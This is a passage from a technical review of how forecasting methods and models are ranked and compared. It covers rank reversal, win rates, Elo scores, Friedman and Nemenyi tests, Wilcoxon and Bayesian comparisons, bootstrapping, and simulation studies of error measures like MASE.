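Gordienko and colleagues found both problems in a benchmark of language models on 57 subjects, where they ranked the models by measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length. On 51 subjects, they found three measures whose majority comparisons between models formed a circle. Average ranks produced no circles, but adding a model reversed the order of others on 44 subjects. On world history, for example, adding Llama-2 to a group of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower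 than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus lost a place on speed.

These results don't show how often circles would occur with forecasting methods. The most accurate language models tend not to be the fastest, whereas a good forecasting method may do well on many similar series. A few conflicting voters are also more likely to produce a circle than hundreds that mostly agree.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An average of scaled errors also uses the sizes of the errors, so it can order the methods consistently without the order of any two depending on the others. However, the evaluator has to decide how to compare an error on one series with an error on another.

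Researchers disagree about whether rank reversal is a fault. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) describes the dispute over the analytic hierarchy process, a method for choosing among options by comparing them on several criteria. Saaty and Vargas argued that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, while Dyer treated many reversals as violations of independence.

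Saaty and Vargas's view has some merit in forecasting, because C's results contain some information about A and B. On series 4 and 5, A lost to C as well as to B, which suggests that its defeats were heavier than B's narrow defeats on the other three. An evaluator who ignores the actual errors can therefore use other methods as rough markers of how far apart two methods are. They are poor markers because their spacing depends on which methods are entered, and a near-copy adds a marker without adding any distance. They are also unnecessary, because the evaluator already has the actual errors.

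### Win rates and Elo scores

Some benchmarks report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a method wins, instead of an average rank. Shchur and colleagues show that the two measures always put the methods in the same order.

On one series, suppose that $L$ methods have a lower error than method $j$ and $T$ methods tie with it. Its rank is

$$r_j = 1 + L + \frac{T}{2}$$

It beats the remaining $M-1-L-T$ methods. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate on the series is

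$$w_j = \frac{M-1-L-T+T/2}{M-1} = 1 - \frac{r_j-1}{M-1}$$

Averaging both sides over the series gives the same relation between the overall win rate $W_j$ and the average rank $\bar{r}_j$, which rearranges to

$$\bar{r}_j = 1 + (M-1)(1-W_j)$$

Method B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons in the example, so its average rank is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The same formula converts published win rates to average ranks. In the original *fev-bench* comparison of 15 models, Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, had a win rate of 88.1% on MASE, which corresponds to an average rank of about 2.7. The seasonal naive forecast had a win rate of 21.0%, which corresponds to an average rank of about 12.1.

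Other benchmarks use Elo scores, named after the rating system for chess players. These come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a strength $\theta$ and assumes that method $j$ beats method $k$ with probability

$$p_{jk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\theta_k)}}$$

Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10 turns them into Elo points, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the observed wins most likely. At that solution, each method's predicted wins match its actual wins:

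$$\sum_{k \ne j} p_{jk} = (M-1)W_j$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger method has a higher probability than a weaker one of beating each of the remaining methods, and a probability above one half of beating the weaker one. Its probabilities therefore have a larger sum, so its win rate must be higher too. This argument requires every method to have a result on every task. If some results are missing, one method may have faced weaker opponents than another. The two rankings can then differ, because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of opponents and the win rate doesn't.

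Elo scores are therefore just as vulnerable to rank reversal as average ranks. In the five-series example, B's score is about 53 points higher than A's, which implies a 42% chance that A beats B, although A beat B on 60% of the series. Without C, A's score is about 70 points higher than B's, which implies exactly the observed 60%.

### Hyndman and Koehler's objections

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler left out ranks because ranks depend on the number of methods and don't show how large the errors are. They also left out the percentage of times that a method beats a benchmark, because it doesn't show the size of the errors either.

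Using the win rate partly answers the first objection, because its scale does not depend on the number of methods. A win rate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an average rank of 1.8 is excellent among 50 methods and poor among two. The win rate still depends on which methods are compared, since winning 70% of the time against weak methods is less impressive than doing so against strong ones.

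*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) replies to the objection about size. People who run a benchmark usually want to identify the best methods, and often don't care about the numerical errors. They can measure the errors only after the events are over, so it is more useful to know whether the same methods will do well on similar problems in future. On this view, a good evaluation produces a similar ranking when repeated in similar circumstances.

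That is a reasonable aim for a research competition, but it is less helpful to a firm that already has a forecasting system and needs to know whether a new one will reduce its errors enough to justify the cost. A stable ranking can also be misleading. A method that wins narrowly on most series and fails badly on a few will keep getting a good average rank when the evaluation is repeated on more series of the same kind.

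Davydenko and Fildes make a similar criticism of "Percent Better", the share of cases in which one method is closer to the actual value than another. It can give a different ranking from the MAE even on a single series. Suppose one method is off by 1 on nine days and by 20 on the tenth, while another is off by 2 every day. The first is better on 90% of days, but its MAE is 2.9, compared with 2 for the second. Ranking methods by their MAE on each series avoids this problem within a series, but a method can still be better on most series and have a larger average error across all of them.

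They also warn about ties, which are common on intermittent series. If two methods tie in 60% of cases, and the first is better in 25% and worse in 15%, the first method's Percent Better is 25%. Counting each tie as half a win raises it to 55%, which correctly puts the first method ahead.

Some evaluators try to account for both the order of the methods and the size of the differences between them. *tspDB* (2019), which introduces a system for making predictions inside a database, compares forecasting algorithms with a weighted Borda count. An algorithm scores 0.5 if it performs as well as the average of the others, and its score approaches 1 as it becomes infinitely better or 0 as it becomes infinitely worse. The score keeps some information about the size of the differences and limits the effect of extreme errors, but it still depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison.

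Shchur and colleagues accept both of Hyndman and Koehler's objections as limits of the win rate, so they report it with a skill score, which depends on the size of the errors and doesn't change when new models are added. The two together are more informative than either alone, though a user still has to choose between them when they favor different models.

### Three ways to score a student competition

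Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, tested whether the choice between ranks and errors made a difference in a competition they ran at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Every week in the winter of 2021–22, students forecast returns on the German stock index DAX and the temperature and wind speed in Berlin. They forecast each variable at five horizons, which made 15 categories. Each forecast consisted of five quantiles, such as a value that the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below. Accuracy was measured with a quantile score, which is lower for better forecasts.

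The scores for returns, temperature and wind were in different units, so the organizers considered a plain average hard to interpret. They instead ranked the participants in each category and averaged the 15 ranks. To encourage regular submissions, they gave any participant who didn't submit forecasts for a variable a score 1% worse than the worst participant's.

Afterwards, the organizers compared this ranking with two others. One added up each participant's skill scores, which measured the improvement over a simple benchmark forecast in each category. This is equivalent to taking an arithmetic mean of scores relative to the benchmark. The other added up the raw scores despite their different units. The three final rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of at least 98.4% between any two. But the participant who came second by average rank came first by raw score, so the choice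 of ranking method could have changed the winner.

Bracher and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual weeks had decided the ranking. They simulated 10,000 seasons by drawing weeks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and ranked the forecasters in each one. The actual winner, who competed under the name Yoda, won 48.5% of these seasons, the runner-up won 31.8%, and ten of the 21 forecasters won none.

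This last result suggests that the three methods agreed so well because the participants differed widely in accuracy, and any reasonable measure will separate good forecasters from poor ones. The agreement is weaker evidence about methods of similar accuracy, where the choice of measure matters most. It also comes from only 15 categories, none of which resembles the fifth series in the example, where a single failure dominates the mean.

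The organizers saw one theoretical advantage in adding up raw scores. The quantile score is proper, meaning that participants get the best expected score by submitting the forecasts they believe. Ranks don't guarantee this, because a participant who cares only about finishing first may do better with a forecast that will usually fail but occasionally beat everyone else.

### Ranking economic forecasters

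Economists ranked forecasters by accuracy long before benchmarks for pretrained models existed. *Small Sample Properties of Quarterly Forecast Errors* (1987) describes two ways to compare forecasters of the US economy. One is to rank them, and the other is to test whether their error measures differ significantly, which requires the errors to satisfy certain statistical assumptions.

In 1987, the economist Herman Stekler took the second approach with 24 groups that had forecast US gross national product between 1977 and 1982. Stekler ranked the groups in each period, which corresponds to a series in a forecasting benchmark, and added up each group's ranks. If all the groups were equally good, their totals should have been similar, so Stekler tested whether the totals differed by more than chance would explain. Stekler concluded that the groups were not equally good.

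Batchelor (1990), in *All Forecasters Are Equal*, showed that Stekler had defined the test statistic incorrectly. With a more appropriate test, the rankings were consistent with the forecasters being equally accurate and differing only by luck. Six years of data may be too few to detect real differences, so this doesn't prove the forecasters were equal. The result shows how easily a table of average ranks can suggest that one forecaster is best, because someone will come first even when all are equally good.

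Later work took the size of the errors into account again. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tested whether all participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters had equal ability. Their test statistic used the forecasters' performance relative to one another and their absolute performance.

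## Statistical tests on average ranks

One method will have the best average rank even if all the methods are equally good, as Batchelor's reanalysis of the US forecasters showed. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce gaps in average rank at least as large as those observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%. Tests on average ranks treat each series as one observation, unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasts of a single series over time.

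### The Friedman test

The usual starting point is a test that Milton Friedman published in 1937. Its hypothesis is that all $M$ methods are equivalent, so that every order of the methods is equally likely on every series. Each method then has an expected rank of $(M+1)/2$. The test statistic measures how far the average ranks $\bar{r}_j$ over $R$ series are from that value:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12R}{M(M+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\bar{r}_j - \frac{M+1}{2}\right)^2$$

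In the earlier example of three methods on five series, the average ranks were 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, and the expected rank is 2. The statistic is therefore

$$\frac{12 \times 5}{3 \times 4}\,(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36) = 2.8$$

If all orders are equally likely, a value of 2.8 or more occurs 37% of the time, so these five series provide no real evidence that the methods differ.

With more series and methods, the evaluator can use a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom instead of counting all the possible orders. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends a correction by Iman and Davenport, because the original test misses too many real differences:

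$$F_F = \frac{(R-1)\,\chi^2_F}{R(M-1) - \chi^2_F}$$

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143, which give a $\chi^2_F$ of 9.28 and an $F_F$ of 3.69. This $F_F$ exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.85, so the four versions are probably not equivalent, but the Friedman test doesn't identify which ones differ.

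### The Nemenyi test and the critical difference

To find out which methods differ, evaluators often follow the Friedman test with the Nemenyi test. If every order is equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks on one series has a variance of $M(M+1)/6$. Averaging over $R$ independent series divides the variance by $R$. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference,

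$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6R}}$$

The multiplier $q$ adjusts for the number of pairs of methods compared. At the 5% level, it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.728 for five and 3.164 for ten.

| | CD for 5 methods | CD for 10 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 series | 1.36 | 3.03 |
| 100 series | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| 3,003 series | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Dividing these gaps by $M-1$ converts them to differences in win rate. With ten methods, a gap of 1.35 places equals 15 percentage points, and a gap of 0.25 equals less than 3.

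The Nemenyi test is conservative and often misses real differences. For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference is 1.25, but the average ranks of the best and worst versions differ by only 1.18. No pair therefore differs significantly, although the Friedman test found that the four are not all equivalent. One reason is that the Nemenyi test corrects for comparing all six pairs. An evaluator who had planned to compare only the original version with each of the other three could have used a threshold of 1.16, and the best version would have differed significantly from the original. Demšar therefore advises against testing every pair when the question is only whether a new method beats existing ones.

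### Critical difference diagrams and comparisons with the best

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places each method on a line according to its average rank and uses a bar to join any group of methods that do not differ significantly. These bars can overlap. At the 10% level, the critical difference in the C4.5 example drops to 1.12. The original version is then significantly worse than the best two, but the remaining version doesn't differ significantly from any of the others. Demšar warns against concluding that this version belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to place it.

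Forecasters often use multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) instead, including for entries in the M3 and M4 competitions. The evaluator draws an interval around each average rank, extending half the critical difference on either side. A method is significantly worse than the best one if their intervals don't overlap. For example, if the best of ten methods has an average rank of 3.9 across 100 series, any method with an average rank above about 5.25 is significantly worse. Hewamalage and colleagues describe MCB as practically equivalent to the Nemenyi test.

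### How the other methods affect the result

Rank reversal also affects these tests. In the example by Benavoli and colleagues, two algorithms have equal average ranks when compared alone, and a test gives a p-value of 1. With the three extra algorithms included, the average ranks of the same two differ by 1.5, which exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4.

Adding algorithms to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In another of their examples, two algorithms have normally distributed scores whose means are 1.5 standard deviations apart. With 20 datasets, the sign test, which just counts wins, detects the difference 94% of the time. If three much better algorithms join the comparison, the test on average ranks detects it only 4.6% of the time. The added algorithms almost always take the top three places, so the gap in average rank between the original two stays the same, but the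 threshold for significance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that adding weak methods can hide a difference in the same way. Suppose an evaluator compares five methods on 100 series, then adds five more that always come last. The gaps between the original five methods' average ranks don't change, but the critical difference rises from 0.61 to 1.35.

Benavoli and colleagues also found the problem in real results. They compared naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, ranking them alongside two other classifiers chosen from a set of five. The difference between the first two was significant in seven of the ten possible groups. They also point out that the critical difference assumes all orders are equally likely, even though evaluators calculate it only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption.

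### Significant differences that don't matter

With enough series, even a tiny advantage becomes statistically significant. If two methods are compared on 3,003 series, one needs to be more accurate on only 51.8% of them, however small the margins. Hewamalage and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because a larger sample makes the result more reliable. This is a fair defense of the test, but a reliable difference can still be too small to matter.

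Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, go further and argue that researchers should abandon significance tests. No two methods are exactly equal, so the hypothesis of no difference is practically always false, and anyone with enough data can reject it. When two classifiers were compared on a hepatitis dataset, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 test results and a significant 0.048 with 100, even though the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point.

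A significant difference in average rank can favor the method with the larger mean error. Suppose 500 series follow the pattern of the earlier five, so that A narrowly beats C on 60% and fails badly on 20%. A's average rank is 0.8 better than C's, which is highly significant because the critical difference for three methods is 0.15. But A's mean MASE is much higher than C's, by more than ten times the standard error of the difference. Both differences are real, so the evaluator can't use a significance test to choose between the two criteria.

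### Series that are not independent

The formula for the critical difference assumes that the $R$ series provide independent evidence, but real series often share shocks. A cold winter raises electricity demand across a region, and a method that handles it well will rank well on many series at once. The same methods also tend to do well on series from the same source, such as the branches of one retailer.

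Even a weak correlation has a large effect. Suppose the difference between two methods' ranks has the same correlation $\rho$ for every pair of series. The variance of the average difference is then $1+(R-1)\rho$ times as large as under independence, so the $R$ series are worth only

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 3,003 series are worth about 97. With 0.05, they are worth about 20. For ten methods, the correct threshold would then be about 1.4 or 3.0 instead of 0.25. Adding more series can't solve the problem, because the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$. Real correlations are uneven, so these figures are only a guide to how much certainty the standard test can overstate.

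Some dependence comes from the design of the evaluation. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) ranks data preparation methods on every combination of dataset and model, and treats each combination as a separate observation in the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, although many share a dataset. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues avoid using the same dataset at several horizons, because the resulting tasks would be correlated and add little information.

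Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't make its ranking stable, because tasks are rarely independent. In a test of language models on 57 subjects, the share of fragile comparisons was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57. But this is weak evidence of dependence, because two of the three criteria for fragility were a low win rate and a small average difference relative to its spread, and adding tasks wouldn't be expected to improve either one, even if the tasks were independent.

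### Tests that compare two methods at a time

Several alternatives use only the results of the two methods being compared. They test different hypotheses, and some require errors on a common scale.

| Procedure | Hypothesis | Affected by other methods? | Needs a common scale across series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | All orders of the methods are equally likely | Yes | No |
| Nemenyi, MCB | Two methods have the same expected rank | Yes | No |
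| Sign test | Each method is equally likely to win a series | No | No |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences are symmetric around zero | No | Yes |
| Bayesian signed-rank | None; it estimates how probable a practical difference is | No | Yes |
| Bootstrap of the win rate | The pairwise win rate is 50% | No | No |
| Bootstrap of the skill score | The geometric mean of the error ratios is 1 | No | No |

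The sign test needs few assumptions but has little power. With 20 series, a method must win 15 to be significantly better.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for the size of the differences. The evaluator subtracts one method's error from the other's on each series, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In the example of five series, A's MASE is 0.10 lower than C's on three series, 0.10 higher on the fourth and 7.80 higher on the fifth. The four smallest differences share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the largest gets 5. The ranks total 7.5 for each method, so the test favors neither, although A has the better average rank and C has the lower mean MASE.

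For more than about 25 series, the evaluator can take the smaller total $T$ and calculate

$$z = \frac{T - R(R+1)/4}{\sqrt{R(R+1)(2R+1)/24}}$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is below −1.96. With 500 series in the same proportions as the five, $z$ is about −0.8.

Benavoli and colleagues prefer the Wilcoxon test or the sign test to tests on average ranks. For the two naive Bayes classifiers, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are present. In an experiment with 1,000 random selections of ten datasets, Demšar found that the Wilcoxon test was more likely to detect a difference than the $t$-test or the sign test. Nobody knew which of those differences were real, so the experiment doesn't show how often each test was right.

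The Wilcoxon test has two drawbacks for forecasting. Its result depends on how the evaluator scales the errors, since raw errors from series in different units can't be ranked together. It also assumes that the differences between the two methods' errors are distributed symmetrically, which is unlikely to hold when one method fails badly on a few series. The logarithm of the ratio of the methods' MAEs often works better than the difference between their MASEs, because the scale cancels and the values are usually less skewed.

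### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten methods form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 90%. Holm's procedure keeps that chance at or below 5%. As *MARS* (2026) describes it, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that pair and all remaining pairs as not significantly different.

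*Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 27 methods for tables of data, applied Holm's procedure to Wilcoxon tests on 142 datasets and found significant differences between 260 of the 351 pairs of methods. One reason for this choice was that the procedure remains valid when the p-values are correlated, as they must be when every test uses the same datasets. But if the datasets themselves are related, each p-value is already too small before the correction, and Holm's procedure doesn't fix that.

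Pairwise tests with Holm's procedure can also give each method a range of possible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) does this with paired $t$-tests. For example, if a method is significantly worse than two of its nine competitors and significantly better than three, its rank is between third and seventh.

The correction brings back the dependence on other methods, because the threshold for one pair depends on the p-values of the rest. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) tested this with time series classifiers in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*. They compared the same four classifiers alongside every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. Across the 3,876 sets, they found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four, and the most common pattern appeared in fewer than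 half of the sets.

Their alternative is the multi-comparison matrix, a grid with a cell for each pair of methods. Each cell contains the mean difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For example, MultiROCKET was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than ROCKET on average over 108 datasets, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and a p-value of 0.0023. Adding another method can't change any of these numbers. The matrix also makes it easy to see when the mean difference and the number of wins favor different methods.

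Without a correction for multiple testing, some of the small p-values in a large matrix will be false positives. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this because a correction also hides real differences, and they see no clear reason to consider either mistake worse. They also recommend treating the p-value as a description of the benchmark results rather than a prediction for new data, because researchers often develop their methods on the same benchmark.

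A method's lead can be fragile even when a Wilcoxon test finds it significant. Oh compared 14 forecasting models on 72 datasets by MAE. Of the 91 pairs, 58% differed significantly, but 62% failed at least one of three checks. The checks required the model with the better mean to win more than 60% of the datasets, have a mean difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, and keep its lead after the removal of any fifth of the datasets. The two percentages add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the pairs differed significantly but failed a check. The third check is strict because the removed datasets can be the ones that favor the leader most.

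### Bayesian comparisons

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that one method is better, which a p-value doesn't. The evaluator first decides which differences are too small to matter. *Time for a Change*, which compares classifiers, sets this threshold at one percentage point of accuracy. The comparison then divides the probability among three outcomes: one classifier is practically better, the other is, or the two are practically equivalent.

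The results for three pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets show how much this can change the conclusion.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Probability of practical equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 10% |
| J48 and J48 graft | Below 0.001 | 100%, after rounding |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 96% |

J48 and its variant are practically equivalent, even though the difference between them is statistically significant. For the last pair, the Wilcoxon test is inconclusive because a large p-value isn't evidence that two methods are equal. The Bayesian comparison directly supports their equivalence.

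Forecasters would have to choose their own threshold, perhaps a 1% difference in MAE, and the right value depends on the consequences of errors. Benavoli and colleagues found that the choice of prior, the assumption made before seeing the data, had little effect on these results. The Bayesian signed-rank test does not assume symmetry, but it still treats the datasets as independent.

### Resampling whole tasks

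The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random samples drawn from the data. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, keeping every model's errors on each task drawn. They repeat this 1,000 times, recalculating the win rate and skill score for each pair of models each time. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. A model has a significant advantage over another if the interval for its win rate lies above 50% or the interval for its skill score lies above zero.

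If one model beats another on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval for its win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so a lead of 20 tasks is barely distinguishable from chance. Shchur and colleagues report intervals only for pairs of models. An interval for one model's overall score would not reliably show whether two models differ, because it would not account for models' tendency to do well or badly on the same tasks.

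The bootstrap works for almost any summary statistic, including the mean MASE, so an evaluator can measure the uncertainty of scaled errors and ranks in the same way. However, the intervals don't correct for the number of pairwise comparisons, which is 105 for 15 models.

Resampling whole tasks accounts for correlation between series in the same task, because those series stay together, but not for correlation between tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks came from 25 datasets, and the four tasks from each dataset always had the same winner. Resampling whole datasets would then widen the interval for a 60% win rate to roughly 40% to 80%.

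If all the test periods cover the same months, a shared shock will affect every task, and resampling tasks or datasets cannot show how the models would have ranked without it. To find that out, the evaluator needs test periods from different times and has to resample the periods, as Bracher and colleagues did with the weeks of their student competition.

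## Experiments on simulated series

Simulation can help show which of two criteria picks the better method, which a significance test can't do. The researcher knows the process that generates the series and can produce thousands of them, and so can distinguish how an error measure generally behaves from chance results on one dataset.

*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* simulates demand for a part that sells in about 20% of periods, almost always one unit at a time. It compares a forecast of zero with exponential smoothing and with Croston's method, which smooths order sizes and the time between orders separately. The paper scores each forecast over 100,000 periods, first against actual demand and then against the mean demand of about 0.2.

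| Forecast | MAE against actual demand | MAE against mean demand |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Croston's method | 0.318 | 0.032 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.321 | 0.074 |

A forecast of zero has by far the lowest error when forecasts are compared with actual demand, and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) would rank them in the same order. Zero has the highest error when they are compared with mean demand. A firm can't make the second comparison exactly with real sales because it doesn't know the true mean.

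Even in a simulation, the evaluator has to choose the right mean to score forecasts against. In another of the paper's experiments, sales come in streaks, with a 70% chance of a sale after a period with a sale and a 30% chance after a period without one. Exponential smoothing reacts to the streaks and has a lower mean squared error than Croston's method, 0.245 against 0.264. The paper still treats Croston's method as better, partly because it assumes from the start that a good measure should rank Croston's method first, and it scores the forecasts against the long-run mean of 0.5. But the mean for the next period is 0.7 or 0.3, depending on whether the last period had a sale, so the squared error seems the better guide here.

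### What the Diebold–Mariano test requires

Franses (2016), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defended MASE on statistical grounds. Someone who compares two forecasts of one series will often want to know whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between the two methods' losses at each time, where the loss may be an absolute error, a squared error or something else. For one-step forecasts, it divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

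$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{\bar d}}$$

If the methods are equally accurate and the test period is long, this statistic should follow a standard normal distribution and fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. That requires the losses to have a finite mean and variance.

Absolute scaled errors meet the requirement whenever absolute errors do, because every error on the series has the same divisor. The divisor cancels in the DM statistic, so MAE and MASE give the same value. Franses's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer absolute errors to percentage errors on a single series, but it offers little evidence about the benefit of scaling across many series, where the divisors differ.

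Percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast have a denominator that changes with every observation and can be close to zero. Suppose the actual values are spread smoothly around zero. Each time the distance from zero halves, the chance of a value that close also halves, but the percentage error doubles. Every halving therefore adds about the same amount to the expected percentage error, so the expected error is infinite.

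Franses checked this with series of 2,000 values generated by

$$y_t = 5x_{1,t} + 5x_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

One model used only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$, so they were equally accurate by design. Franses fitted both to the first 1,000 observations and forecast the rest one step ahead, refitting each time. He repeated this 10,000 times with inputs that averaged zero, and again with inputs that averaged 10 and −10. The DM statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors. It was far from normal for absolute percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast. Its distribution for these measures also changed between the two sets of inputs, so a researcher using them wouldn't know which threshold to apply.

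Franses published histograms of the statistic but no rejection rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would find a false difference. The experiment also puts percentage errors at a disadvantage, because both designs center the series on zero. Sales that always stay between 900 and 1,100 would have finite percentage errors and could meet the requirement. For the symmetric measure, Franses used Makridakis's version, which has no upper limit. Chen and Yang's version can't exceed 200%, so its mean and variance are always finite.

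### One bad forecast out of ten

Chen and colleagues tested how error measures respond to particular kinds of error, using small artificial examples. They wanted to compare existing measures with their own, the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error (UMBRAE). It starts from the bounded ratio described earlier, the method's error divided by the sum of its own error and the baseline's. The average of these ratios, $B$, lies between 0 and 1, and a final step converts it back to an ordinary ratio:

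$$\text{UMBRAE} = \frac{B}{1-B}$$

If a method's error is half the baseline's on all ten forecasts, every bounded ratio is 1/3 and UMBRAE is 0.5. If the error on one of the ten then becomes very large, its ratio approaches 1, $B$ approaches 0.4, and UMBRAE approaches but never exceeds 0.67.

In the first test, the series had ten values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. One set of forecasts was off by about 10%. Three other sets were identical to it except for an increasingly bad forecast of the eighth value. The worst of these raised MASE to about 15 times its value for the original set and the root mean squared error to about 36 times, while UMBRAE changed least of all the measures.

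The bad forecast must have missed by roughly 140 times the usual amount to raise an average of ten errors fifteenfold. Chen and colleagues assume that one such failure shouldn't have much effect on a method's overall score. That is sensible if the failure is a typing error in the data, but if a firm would have ordered stock based on the forecast, MASE measures the damage more accurately.

The second test compared forecasts that were all 10% too high with forecasts that were all 10% too low. Every measure gave both the same score except the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which was 9.5% for the high forecasts and 10.5% for the low ones. The ordinary percentage error (MAPE) gave equal scores despite its bias towards low forecasts, so equal scores on this test are weak evidence that a measure is unbiased.

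In the third test, the series grew from 2 to 144 along the Fibonacci sequence. One set of forecasts was always 20% too high, and the other had the same absolute errors in reverse order, so it missed the first value, 2, by 28.8. MASE was the same for both. MAPE was 20% for the first set and about 240% for the second, and UMBRAE differed moderately. The two sets are equally good if each unit of error matters equally, but Chen and colleagues consider the equal MASE values a weakness of the measure.

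Chen and colleagues acknowledge that UMBRAE's resistance to outliers can distort its value. If a method's errors are typically twice the baseline's, UMBRAE can be about 1.67 instead of 2. The researchers chose the artificial data to expose the weaknesses of existing measures, so the tests show how the measures behave but not which one leads to choosing better forecasting methods.

### Longer test periods

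Corani and colleagues found that when scores are skewed, the mean rank, the median and the win rate can favor a wrong model over the true one. They also found that all the criteria come to agree as test periods grow longer.

The spare part with a demand of 5 in 30% of periods shows why. In the long run, the mean forecast of 1.5 has a lower squared error than a forecast of zero. But if each series has only one test period, zero is exactly right on 70% of the series and has the lower error on those. For any number of test periods, zero has the lower squared error on a series whenever demand occurs in fewer than 15% of them.

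| Test periods per series | Share of series on which zero wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 12 | 9% |
| 24 | 4% |

Forecasting zero therefore gives the better average rank when the test periods are very short, but forecasting 1.5 does when they are longer. Forecasting 1.5 has the lower expected mean squared error at every length. As the test period grows, the average error on each series settles near its expected value, so the forecast with the lower expected error ranks first on almost every series.

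Testing over more periods does not correct an unsuitable error measure. Under absolute error, a forecast of zero has the lower expected error, and its share of wins rises from 70% with one test period to 88% with twelve. The mean and the average rank are then both better for the zero forecast, even though it has no practical use.

### Nine processes and four lengths

Khaled and El-Kotory ran the largest of these experiments in *Foundation or Formula?*, generating 7,200 series from nine known processes. The processes include seasonality, jumps in level, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. Each process produced 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 36 scenarios. All the methods forecast the next 12 steps.

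The 200 series in a scenario differ only by chance, so the variation in their MASE scales shows how reliable the scale is. On one seasonal process with a 12-month season, 24 observations leave only 12 seasonal differences to average. The standard deviation of the scale across series was 0.33 of its mean at that length, compared with 0.09 for series of 200 observations. If the scale is a third too low on one series and a third too high on another, a one-unit error counts twice as much on the first. On a second seasonal process, the ratio was between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length, so a longer history doesn't always make the scale more reliable. The trend of that process drifts over time, which probably makes the typical change over a year drift too.

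Comparisons between methods suffer much less, because the scale cancels in the ratio of their MASEs on the same series.

### Intermittent demand

One of the nine processes closely resembles the spare part, with an average demand of 5 in 30% of periods. On this process, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 had a lower mean MASE than the naive forecast at every series length, for example 0.69 against 1.01 with 200 observations, and the differences were highly significant in a $t$-test. They were not significant at any length in the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate than the naive forecast on 64.5% to 72% of the series, so ranking the two by win rate or average rank would put the naive forecast first.

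The last value of the history probably explains this. It is zero in about 70% of cases, and the naive forecast is then zero for all 12 steps, which scores well under MASE. In the other cases, the naive forecast repeats an order of about 5 every month and scores badly, which raises its mean MASE.

Overall, the $t$-test and the Wilcoxon test agreed in 163 of 180 comparisons between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods, and the largest group of disagreements came from this process.

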